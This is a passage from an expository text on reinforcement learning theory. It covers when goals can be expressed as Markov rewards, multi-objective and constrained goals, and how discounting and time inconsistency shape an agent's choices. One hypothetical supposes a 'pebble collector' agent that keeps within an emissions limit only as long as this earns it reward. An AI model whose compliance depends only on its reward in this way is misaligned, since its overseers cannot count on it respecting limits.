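A utility is a score for a whole history, whereas rewards arrive one step at a time. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, we can simply pay the agent for each change in utility:

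$$r_t = u(h_t) - u(h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. When we add these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. So any goal that satisfies the four axioms can be written as a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on the whole history. But calculating such a reward requires remembering the entire history, which may be more than any real agent or observer can store. Researchers therefore usually work with a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, and not every goal that satisfies the four axioms has one.

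### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the ranking also satisfies a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference". Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ be the future A with that step put in front. In terms of utility, the axiom is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. An extra step at the beginning may shrink the difference between two futures, by a factor that depends only on that step, but it may not reverse the difference.

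Suppose $\gamma(t)$ is always 1, and a person has an even chance of a concert or a dull evening, with an hour's queue before one of them. Under the axiom, the person does not care which one has the queue. Someone who would rather queue for the dull evening, so as not to delay the concert, needs a discount factor below 1.

When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history takes the familiar form of a reward plus a discounted remainder:

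$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The ranking determines the discount factor as well as the reward. A constant factor of 1 gives the plain sum, and a constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted sum. If the factor drops to 0 at some step, later rewards don't count, as at the end of a game.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines whether a designer can always find a reward that conveys a given task to a learning agent. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. A ranking of trajectories can convey instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point within twenty". The paper proves that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

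The proof uses two states and two actions, and the agent has to take each action in exactly one of the states. For example, suppose that someone has one drink in the morning and one in the evening, and wants a tea and a coffee each day in either order. Let $m_T$ and $m_C$ be the rewards for tea and coffee in the morning, and $e_T$ and $e_C$ the rewards in the evening. The two acceptable days earn

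$$m_T + e_C \quad\text{and}\quad m_C + e_T$$

and the two unacceptable days earn

$$m_T + e_T \quad\text{and}\quad m_C + e_C$$

The two acceptable days have a combined reward of $m_T + m_C + e_T + e_C$, and so do the two unacceptable days. If each acceptable day earned more than either unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have a larger total, so no choice of rewards works. Discounting the evening does not help, since it changes both totals equally.

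This goal violates the fifth axiom because the first step reverses the difference between the two futures instead of shrinking it. Coffee is a better evening drink than tea if the morning drink was tea, but a worse one if it was coffee.

The designer can fix this by including the morning's drink in the state. There are then two evening states, and the designer can give 1 point in each for the drink the person has not yet had. So whether a Markov reward can express a goal depends partly on what the state includes.

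In another, less convincing example from the paper, a designer wants the agent to take a particular action in a state it can never reach. No reward can favour a policy that would take that action over one that would not, because both receive the same total. Bowling and colleagues deny that this is a difference in goals, since the two policies produce identical histories.

### Testing whether a reward exists

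Designers can check by computer whether a Markov reward expresses a given task. For any policy, one can calculate $\rho(s,a)$, the expected number of times that the agent will take action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The policy's value is then

$$V = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Because the numbers $\rho(s,a)$ do not depend on the rewards, requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards $R(s,a)$. Linear programming, a standard method, can solve many of these inequalities together. The algorithm in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* looks for the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the widest margin. If it cannot find a margin above zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

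Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, since an environment with 10 states and 3 actions has 59,049 deterministic policies. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state. If just one policy is acceptable, it makes 20 comparisons. These are enough because any unacceptable policy can be turned into the optimal one by improving it one state at a time, and the last unacceptable policy in that series is always one of the 20.

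The team ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of these sets. The more the policies in a set differed from one another, the less often a Markov reward could express it. But most of people's goals are unlike a random set of policies, so these results are weak evidence about how often real goals are inexpressible.

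A further theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This may matter more to designers, because a designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may be unable to choose a suitable reward.

### Multipliers and varying discounts

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) use a weaker assumption than the fifth axiom. Their assumption, memorylessness, is that the past should never change which of two futures is better. They prove that memorylessness and the four axioms together imply that each step has two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything afterwards.

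A late night is an example. Suppose it is worth 2 points but leaves a person tired, which halves the value of the next day. A hike is worth 10 points and a dull day 2. Before a hike, the late night lowers the total from 10 to $2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$. Before a dull day, it raises the total from 2 to $2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. The person should therefore stay up late only if the next day is dull. No plain sum of rewards gives this result, because the late night would need a negative reward in one case and a positive reward in the other. (As with the drinks, a state that recorded tiredness would solve the problem.)

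Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum, because it forces every multiplier to equal 1. They conclude that expected cumulative reward may not be enough for goals that are only memoryless. Bowling and colleagues would accept the late-night goal, because they count a sum as cumulative even if its discount changes from step to step. Both groups are right about the mathematics but interpret "cumulative" differently.

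Pitis also argues for a varying discount. In the 2019 paper's example, someone walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. The walker can jump down one path at a time but cannot climb back. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 immediately, or 70 after a one-step delay. Jumping down twice in a row from the high path is worth 70 immediately, or 60 after a one-step delay.

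With a discount factor of 0.9, one step along the middle path must earn $70 - 0.9 \times 80 = -2$, so staying there forever is worth $-2/(1-0.9) = -20$. A step along the high path must earn $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$, so staying there forever is worth −30. The rewards therefore rank the middle path above the high one, although the walker prefers the high path. With these numbers, the high path is worth 10 less than the middle one whatever the discount factor.

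A discount factor that depends on the path reproduces all the values. On the high path each step earns 25 with a discount factor of 0.5, and on the middle path each step earns 0 with a factor of 0.875. Staying on the high path is then worth $25 + 0.5 \times 50 = 50$, as required. Pitis also allows factors above 1 at some steps, provided that the distant future still counts for less and less in the long run.

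### Play now, work later

Even if each of several objectives has its own Markov reward, the combination may not. In an example from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, a person chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because the person cares much less about playing later than about playing now. Work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. Adding the two values gives:

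| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But at the next step the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, so the same plan looks best again. The person puts off work every time and ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

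To carry out the best plan, the agent has to remember that it has already played. It can do this by keeping a weight for each objective and multiplying each weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. Both weights start at 1. After one step, the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing again first is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.70 = 2.68$, so the agent now starts work.

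Pitis proves that some such memory is necessary. Suppose the combination satisfies the four axioms, and two options are equally good under it whenever they are equally good under every objective. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that its value is a weighted sum of the separate values. For the agent to keep to its plans without memory, the weights have to stay the same, and one discount factor has to apply to the whole sum. But each of the two parts shrinks at its own rate as it moves into the future, so one factor can fit both only if those rates are equal.

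The drawback of remembering the weights is that the preferences of the first moment govern all later moments. As a compromise, Pitis lets old weights gradually fade. In one calculation, the person slowly goes from wanting to play only now to wanting to play every tenth step. With slow fading, the best plan is to play once, work for 50 steps and then play every tenth step. Judged by the preferences of the first step, this plan is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

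### Several objectives in one number

Silver and colleagues hold that a single reward can represent several objectives by weighting them. Sutton said after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", but the speakers that day disagreed. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that an agent should receive a vector, with a separate number for each objective, because some compromises between objectives can't be produced by any choice of weights.

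For example, suppose a driverless taxi can drive fast, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, or gently, scoring 0 for speed and 10 for comfort. It can also compromise and score 4 on both. If speed has weight $w$ and comfort $1-w$, the three styles earn $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the first two is at least 5, so the taxi never compromises.

A defender of weighting can answer that alternating between fast and gentle trips averages 5 on both objectives, which is better than 4. But a passenger may want every trip to be tolerable. The designer could then score each trip by the lower of its two numbers, which gives the compromise 4 and the other styles 0. This score is still a single number, and it satisfies all four axioms, but nobody can calculate it one moment at a time. As Vamplew and colleagues point out about a similar case, something has to keep running totals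 for each objective, and the agent receives no reward until the end. So the example shows that weighted sums are too restrictive and that a single number may be inconvenient, but not that a single number is insufficient.

The vector also has practical advantages. If the passengers' priorities change, an agent trained on one combined number has to learn again from new rewards, while an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt much faster. In their work on avoiding harmful side effects, Vamplew and colleagues also found that a single-number agent was sometimes much harder to tune to behave safely. These are reasons to prefer vectors when building and training an agent, but even their vector-based agent eventually turns the vector into one number, using a function that represents what its user wants.

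### Limits on averages

A constraint on an average is harder to express as a sum of rewards. Suppose a factory's goal is to maximise profit while keeping its expected emissions at or below 100 units a day. The old furnace makes a profit of 10 and emits 110 units, while the new one makes 5 and emits 100. The new furnace is better because the old one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the factory closes for the day, with no profit and no emissions if it does. The old furnace then makes 5 on average and emits 55, while the new one makes 2.5 and emits 50. Both are within the limit, so the old furnace is better. The coin toss has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

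The factory's best policy is to run the old furnace on a randomly chosen 10 days out of 11 and close on the other, which gives average emissions of exactly 100 and a profit of about 9.1. No reward can make this the *only* best policy. If a random mixture of policies has the highest expected sum of rewards, each policy in the mixture has the same expected sum, so running the old furnace every day would score just as well.

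Bowling and colleagues discuss similar constraints and conclude that these constraints do not always fit their notion of a goal. That conclusion preserves the reward hypothesis only by narrowing what it covers. Governments set limits on average emissions, and a manager who tries to meet one at the lowest cost seems to have a goal in the ordinary sense.

Some goals that involve risk can be written as a sum of rewards if the agent remembers more. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, and cares much more about a predictable total than a high one. It should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. This requires remembering the first reward, and Bowling and colleagues note that adding it to the state solves the problem. However, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that the independence axiom also excludes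 some attitudes to risk altogether.

### Values that nobody can compare

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* also questions completeness. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may be incomparable, such as happiness and justice. If they are, for some pairs of outcomes, neither is better and the two are not equally good.

A small bonus can show whether someone is indifferent between two outcomes or unable to compare them. If they are indifferent, adding a pound to one outcome makes it the better one. Someone who cannot compare a career in music with a career in law will probably still be unable to after an extra pound a year. A reward cannot represent this, because if both careers have 5 points, the extra pound raises one above 5 and makes it better, and if their points differ, one was already better.

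Someone who has to act will choose one career anyway, and a reward can reproduce that choice, but it cannot record that there was no fact about which career was better. This could matter if an agent acts on someone else's behalf, since that person might want the agent to ask instead of deciding on a tiny difference in reward. *Three Dogmas* suggests that researchers notice what rewards exclude and remain open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical formulas, though it does not recommend giving up rewards.

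### Goals that matter infinitely more

Another kind of goal has an absolute priority, such as never killing a patient. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real numbers cannot represent such priorities because they have the Archimedean property: any positive number, however small, will exceed any given number if it is added to itself enough times.

His example is a robot surgeon that could make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. "Significantly" means that the rewards must differ by at least some fixed amount, say 1 point. If the penalty for killing the patient is 1,000 points, then after 1,000 steps down the series, the penalty for a mistake is at least as large. A larger penalty for killing the patient only moves the problem further down the series.

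Penalties with smaller and smaller gaps between them would keep the order right, such as 0, ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on for the mistakes and 1 for death. But the later mistakes would then be penalised almost as heavily as death, and the surgeon's employers don't think they are almost as bad. Because one can also doubt that the series of mistakes is endless, Alexander gives a mathematical version in which an agent writes down theories and gets larger rewards for logically stronger ones. There he can prove that an endless series of ever stronger theories exists, with another theory significantly stronger than all of them.

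A very large finite reward cannot always stand in for an infinite one. Alexander shows this with two buttons. The red button always gives 1 point. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of 2, and nothing on other presses. An agent with the true goal should keep pressing blue forever. If the designer replaces infinity with a million points, the agent will switch to red after blue press 1,048,576, because the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away and red gives more points per press.

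The designer could make the rewards grow with the waits, but Alexander objects that this writes the answer into the reward, which is possible only because the environment is so simple. A better reply is that if the agent can press at most $T$ times and rewards are summed without discounting, any single reward larger than $T$ exceeds the total the red button could give. That finite reward produces exactly the right choices, so the example is a problem only for agents that discount or whose lives have no known limit.

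Absolute priorities also conflict with the continuity axiom, which implies that some risk of death is small enough to accept for an otherwise better result. Patients accept such a risk whenever they have minor surgery, so their preferences may be less absolute than they sound. To represent priorities that are absolute, Alexander suggests using rewards from a number system that includes infinite values.

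### What inexpressible goals mean for intelligence

If limits on averages, incomparable values or absolute priorities count as goals, then not every goal can be written as a sum of rewards, however much the agent remembers. This weakens the argument that combines McCarthy's definition of intelligence with the reward hypothesis, because a system that could maximise any reward would still be unable to adopt some goals.

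Alexander goes further and concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a general intelligence should have no trouble attempting tasks like his. But an agent can attempt a task for the sake of some other reward. Suppose the factory's owner gives the pebble collector pebbles for keeping within the emissions limit. The collector's own goal is still a plain sum, but to get the pebbles it has to understand the limit and work out how to meet it. It will respect the limit only as long as this brings it pebbles. That is a good reason for the owner to worry, but it doesn't show that the collector lacks intelligence.

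The behaviour claim needs only one expressible goal whose best policy is intelligent. Such a goal exists for any intelligent policy, because every policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards the agent for following it. This is the trick that threatened to make the reward-is-enough hypothesis empty. Pitis's 2019 paper has a more informative result. If a goal satisfies the paper's axioms and has an optimal policy, then for any fixed discount factor below 1 there is a reward under which the same policy is optimal and has the same value. In the cliff example, the rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 correctly lead the walker to jump down to the low path as soon as possible, and misrank only the inferior plans.

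Those wrong rankings matter more for the learning claim, because an agent that is still learning has to choose among inferior plans. A walker that has not yet discovered it can jump would start on the middle path, at −20, rather than the high path, at −30. By its designer's standards, it would lose 50 points and gain nothing in return.

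## How does discounting change what the agent does?

Most designers, like the one in the cliff example, set the discount factor below 1, often for reasons largely unrelated to what they want the agent to achieve.

One reason to discount rewards is to make it possible to compare agents that run forever. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 point per step and an agent that earns 2 both have an infinite total. With γ = 0.9, their totals are 10 and 20. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) notes that one can also justify discounting by assuming that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. The weight $\gamma^k$ is then the probability that it will still be alive to collect a reward $k$ steps away. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) explains that a smaller γ can also make learning easier, because it gives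 later rewards and actions less credit, which narrows the search for a good policy.

These reasons favour giving less weight to later rewards, but most of them do not require geometric discounting, in which the weights are powers of γ. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), economists chose geometric discounting because it was easy to work with, and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. Legg and Hutter prefer not to discount. They argue that if waiting is risky, the environment can already include that risk. Their approach works only in environments where the total reward stays finite, and it gives the designer no simple way to set how far ahead the agent looks.

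### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the first $n$ of them make up $1-\gamma^n$ of the total. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 10, and the first 10 steps have 65 per cent of the weight. With γ = 0.99, the sum is 100, and the first 100 steps have 63 per cent. This is why 1/(1 − γ) steps is used as the effective horizon. It is also the average lifespan of an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step.

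The agent can still act for the sake of rewards beyond its effective horizon. In the earlier example, it could have 1 point now or 10 points after 20 steps. It waits if

$$10\,\gamma^{20} > 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma > 10^{-1/20} \approx 0.891$$

With γ = 0.85, the 10 points are worth 0.39 now, so the agent takes the 1 point. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 1.22, so it waits, even though the reward is 20 steps away, twice its effective horizon. At γ = 0.9, increasing the reward from 10 points to 100 only about doubles the longest wait the agent would accept, from 21 steps to 43.

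Raising the discount factor further above 0.891 does not change the agent's choice. Lefebvre and Durand cite a general theorem that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy stays the same. In such an environment, "long-horizon" can be defined exactly as having a discount factor above this threshold.

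But the threshold depends on the environment. If the 10 points came after 200 steps, the threshold would be 0.989, and a longer delay would raise it. No discount factor below 1 is high enough for every environment, so the same agent can be far-sighted in one environment and short-sighted in another.

Suppose the pebble collector makes one decision per second and needs ten years to build a profitable corporation. With γ = 0.99, its effective horizon is 100 seconds, and it would never start. An effective horizon of ten years requires a γ of about 0.999999997. This figure depends on the length of a step, a problem that continuous time makes more obvious. The argument that a simple reward produces many abilities therefore depends on a discount factor high enough for the slowest project that requires them.

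### Abandoned plans

Even a far-sighted agent may fail to carry out its plans. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) found that someone who makes the best plan today will generally not follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected.

Strotz distinguishes between weighting a future pleasure by its date and weighting it by how far off it is. Someone may value champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and this weight does not change as the day approaches. If they instead give the champagne little weight because the day is far off, the weight probably rises as the day gets closer, and only this kind of weighting can lead them to change their plans.

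Suppose a reward's weight $w(d)$ depends only on its delay $d$. A choice between two rewards $m$ steps apart then depends on the ratio $w(d+m)/w(d)$. This ratio must be the same for every $d$ if the agent is never to change its mind as both rewards approach. Strotz proved that only geometric discounting, $w(d)=\gamma^d$, has this property.

The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, for example with $w(d)=1/(1+d)$. Consider a choice between 10 points and 15 points that arrive three steps later:

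| When the 10 points arrive | Value of the 10 points | Value of the 15 points | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.00 | 3.75 | 10 points |
| In 5 steps | 1.67 | 1.67 | Neither |
| In 10 steps | 0.91 | 1.07 | 15 points |

When both rewards are far away, the agent plans to wait for the 15 points. Once the 10 points are fewer than five steps away, it switches to taking them, although it has learned nothing new. A geometric discounter with γ above 0.874 prefers the 15 points at any distance.

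People often choose like the hyperbolic agent. Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) lists half a dozen experiments whose results do not fit a constant discount factor.

Strotz describes two sensible responses for someone who notices the problem. They can bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan they will actually follow.

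### Discounting that changes with age

Strotz assumed that the agent uses the same curve throughout its life. Lattimore and Hutter allow the curve to change with age. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent of age $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t \ge k$$

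To stay time-consistent, an agent can rescale its weights on future rewards over time only if it keeps their ratios the same. Strotz's result is the special case in which each weight depends only on how far ahead the reward is. Each weight must then be a constant multiple of the one before, so the discount curve is geometric.

Many other discounting patterns are also time-consistent. For example, an agent can count every reward equally up to step 1,000 and ignore all rewards after that. It can also give a reward at step $t$ the weight $1/t^2$, regardless of the agent's age. This second pattern is an example of power discounting, under which the agent's effective horizon grows roughly in proportion to its age.

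Age can even make a hyperbolic curve consistent. Some economists and biologists have explained hyperbolic discounting as uncertainty about the risk of death. Suppose an agent doesn't know its death rate $\lambda$ and considers high rates less likely, with probability density $e^{-\lambda}$. Its chance of surviving for a time $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

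which is the hyperbolic curve in the table. But survival is evidence that the death rate is low. After 10 steps, the agent's chance of surviving another three is 11/14, so the 15 points are worth 11.8 to it and it keeps to its plan. The reversal in the table happens only if the agent ignores this evidence and starts again with the original curve.

A time-inconsistent agent can end up with the lowest possible reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. If the agent counts only the present step and the next, the next step always offers slightly more, so it keeps planning to stop then, never does, and receives nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4.

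If the short-sighted agent knows about its habit, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game. One stable arrangement is to stop at every even-numbered step. The agent then waits once, because it can rely on itself to stop next time, and receives 2/3. Another is to stop at every odd-numbered step, which gives it 1/2 immediately. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable arrangement always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several, as there are here, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agent will choose.

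Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount in the same inconsistent way. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this seldom causes the programs serious trouble, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

Time inconsistency makes it unclear what "maximises long-term reward" means. At each step the short-sighted agent chooses the best action by its current discount weights, but its overall behaviour maximises none of the sums it has used. The behaviour claim is about the best policy for a given sum, so it applies only to an agent that keeps the same sum throughout.

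### Are impatient animals irrational?

Hyperbolic discounting is also common in animals. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, *eLife*) shows that an animal that maximises its average reward per unit of time would appear to discount hyperbolically, although many researchers have taken such discounting as a sign of irrationality.

Suppose an animal makes the same choice again and again, with an unrewarded interval $t_{\text{out}}$ between rounds. A reward $r$ after a delay $t$ brings in $r/(t_{\text{out}}+t)$ per unit of time. An immediate reward $v$ would bring in $v/t_{\text{out}}$. The two are equally good if

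$$v = \frac{r}{1 + t/t_{\text{out}}}$$

This is a hyperbolic curve, although the animal doesn't discount at all. If $t_{\text{out}}$ is one step, it is the curve in the table. Taking 10 points immediately earns 10 per step, while waiting three steps for 15 earns 3.75. If both rewards come ten steps later in every round, the rates are 0.91 and 1.07, so waiting is better. The extra three steps bring in 5 extra points in both cases, but in the first case the animal could have used them to earn 30.

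The analysis explains why preferences differ between short and long delays, but not why anyone would abandon a plan. In the second case, an animal that has waited ten steps should still wait for the 15 points, because every round will include those ten steps, whereas a hyperbolic discounter would switch to the smaller, earlier reward. Experiments that offer a choice only at the start of each round cannot distinguish the two.

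According to Sutlief and colleagues, animals are close to optimal when they accept or reject a single offer, but too impatient when they choose between a small early reward and a larger late one. The team proposes that this pattern arises because animals give too little weight to the time they spend outside the activity they are considering. This explanation comes from a theoretical analysis of which errors would fit the pattern, and experimenters have yet to test it directly.

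### Exploration

A constant effective horizon has a drawback even for a time-consistent agent, because it limits how much the agent will explore. The usual example is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among levers whose payouts it has to learn.

Take the two levers from the AIXI example. Lever A always pays 0.5, and lever B pays either 1 every time or nothing. If the agent believes that B is the good kind with probability $q$, trying it once increases the discounted sum only if

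$$q > \frac{1}{h+1}$$

where $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, $h$ is 10 and the agent needs $q$ to be above 9.1 per cent. If $q$ is 5 per cent, it pulls A forever. A single test would cost half a point at most, while never testing loses half a point on every step if B is good. From the agent's own point of view this is correct, because most of those later steps hardly count.

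If the levers pay out at random, the agent may try a good lever, have bad luck, and rate it so low that another trial is not worth the reward given up. It then never corrects the mistake. Lattimore and Hutter note that a geometrically discounting Bayesian agent therefore suffers linear regret in bandit problems, meaning that the reward it loses, compared with always pulling the best lever, grows in proportion to time. With other algorithms, this loss grows only in proportion to the logarithm of time.

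If $h$ grows with the agent's age, the threshold $1/(h+1)$ falls towards zero, and the agent eventually tests even the 5 per cent lever. This is an instance of Hutter's result that a growing horizon helps a Bayesian agent where mistakes are reversible. The result does not extend to every environment.

### Three discount curves in a simulation

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compared the discount curves in AIXIjs, a program that simulates agents like AIXI in small worlds. The agent had a correct description of its environment, so the experiment isolates the effect of discounting and does not test exploration. At each step, the agent could take 4 points or move along a path that gave 1,000 points after six steps and nothing before. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward yielded 792 points and always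 following the path yielded 33,000.

With geometric discounting, the agent took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and followed the path when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it wavered, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to the approximate search it used for planning. A γ of 0.6 gives an effective horizon of only 2.5 steps, but the distant reward was 250 times as large as the near one.

The hyperbolic curve had the form $1/(1+\kappa d)^\beta$, where κ controls how steeply it falls. The agent behaved consistently at every setting of κ except 1.8. At that setting, it planned at each step to take the 4 points once more before setting off for the 1,000, so it never left.

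With κ = 1.8 and β = 2, the formula produces this procrastination. Setting off at once is worth 10 points, because the large reward is five steps away and has a weight of 0.01. Taking the 4 points first lowers the value of the large reward to 7.2, for a total of 11.2. The agent faces the same comparison at the next step.

With power discounting, the agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally always followed the path. It earned 15,412 points. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to a growing horizon.

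The published settings cast doubt on both of these results. With the published β of 1, setting off at once would be worth 100 points to the hyperbolic agent, against about 89 for taking the 4 points first. With the published weights of $t^{-1.01}$, the first 1,000 points would be worth about 164 to the power agent from the first step. An exact maximiser with either curve would have followed the path immediately, so the early short-sightedness probably came from the approximate search or from an error in the settings. The theorems on time consistency do not depend on the simulation, but the simulation is only weak evidence that agents behave as the theorems predict.

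### When a shorter horizon earns more

A longer horizon has mostly helped in the cases so far, where the agents knew their environment or, in the bandit problem, reasoned perfectly about what they did not know. An agent that plans with a model estimated from little data, and treats that model as correct, can earn more long-term reward by using a shorter horizon.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ defines the sum of rewards the designer cares about, and the agent plans with a factor γ that may be smaller. Jiang and colleagues explain that a smaller γ helps by protecting against overfitting, where a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns.

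If γ is 0, the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. With known rewards and no ties, only one policy can then come out best, whatever the agent believes about the effects of its actions. As γ rises, more policies can come out best under some belief or other. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024. An agent with more policies to choose from has more opportunities to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model. (This count assumes that rewards depend on the action as well as the state. For the state-only rewards that Harwood and colleagues studied, any policy can be best at any γ above 0.)

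Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The total is usually smallest at some intermediate $\gamma$.

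They tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, scoring every policy with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. Each agent built its model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

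The same pattern appeared in a larger problem where the agent had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of random futures. The agent earned the most reward with an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later work supports and refines this finding. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) again found that intermediate discount factors did best and that the best factor rose as the model improved. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Wu and colleagues let the horizon vary from state to state, so that the agent looks far ahead only where its model's accumulated errors are small. In *POMRL* (2022), accurate prior knowledge lengthened the best horizon, much as extra data did.

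Lefebvre and Durand add that the benefit depends on the environment. When actions have little effect on what happens next, as with Hutter's umbrella, a short horizon does almost no harm. Their results also suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent cannot see the whole state, as in most practical problems.

None of this counts against the behaviour claim, because the policy that maximises the long-term sum is still the best policy. The difficulty is in learning it, because an agent that collects its own data needs a long horizon to make exploration worthwhile but should not trust long plans while its data are scarce. The agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiments did not face this conflict because their data came from random actions.

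### Discount factors in practice

The horizon of some well-known game-playing systems changed during training. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, made about 7.5 decisions per second. During training in 2018, OpenAI raised its γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the effective horizon from about one minute to more than seven. In a later experiment, OpenAI continued training an already trained version, increasing its horizon from about three minutes. The agent won more often with longer horizons, though each further increase helped less.

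DeepMind's Agent57 was the first program to score above a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common Atari test set. It trained a family of policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 (effective horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps) and learned which to favour in each game. A long horizon matters in the skiing game, for example, where the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run.

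Lefebvre and Durand report that people working in simulated environments tend to copy the high discount factors of the Atari literature, while those with real applications and little data often set γ to 0 and treat each decision separately. Setting γ to 0 is reasonable for a recommendation service if today's suggestion does not affect how the customer responds tomorrow. If it does, the system will ignore that effect, however much data it collects.

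## What if the agent's life ends, or never ends?

A discounting agent always has more future ahead of it, but it gives less weight to rewards the further away they are. A designer can instead count every reward equally up to a last step, but the agent then becomes short-sighted as that step approaches. If every reward counts equally and there is no last step, the agent may postpone collecting its reward indefinitely.

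### Working backwards from the last step

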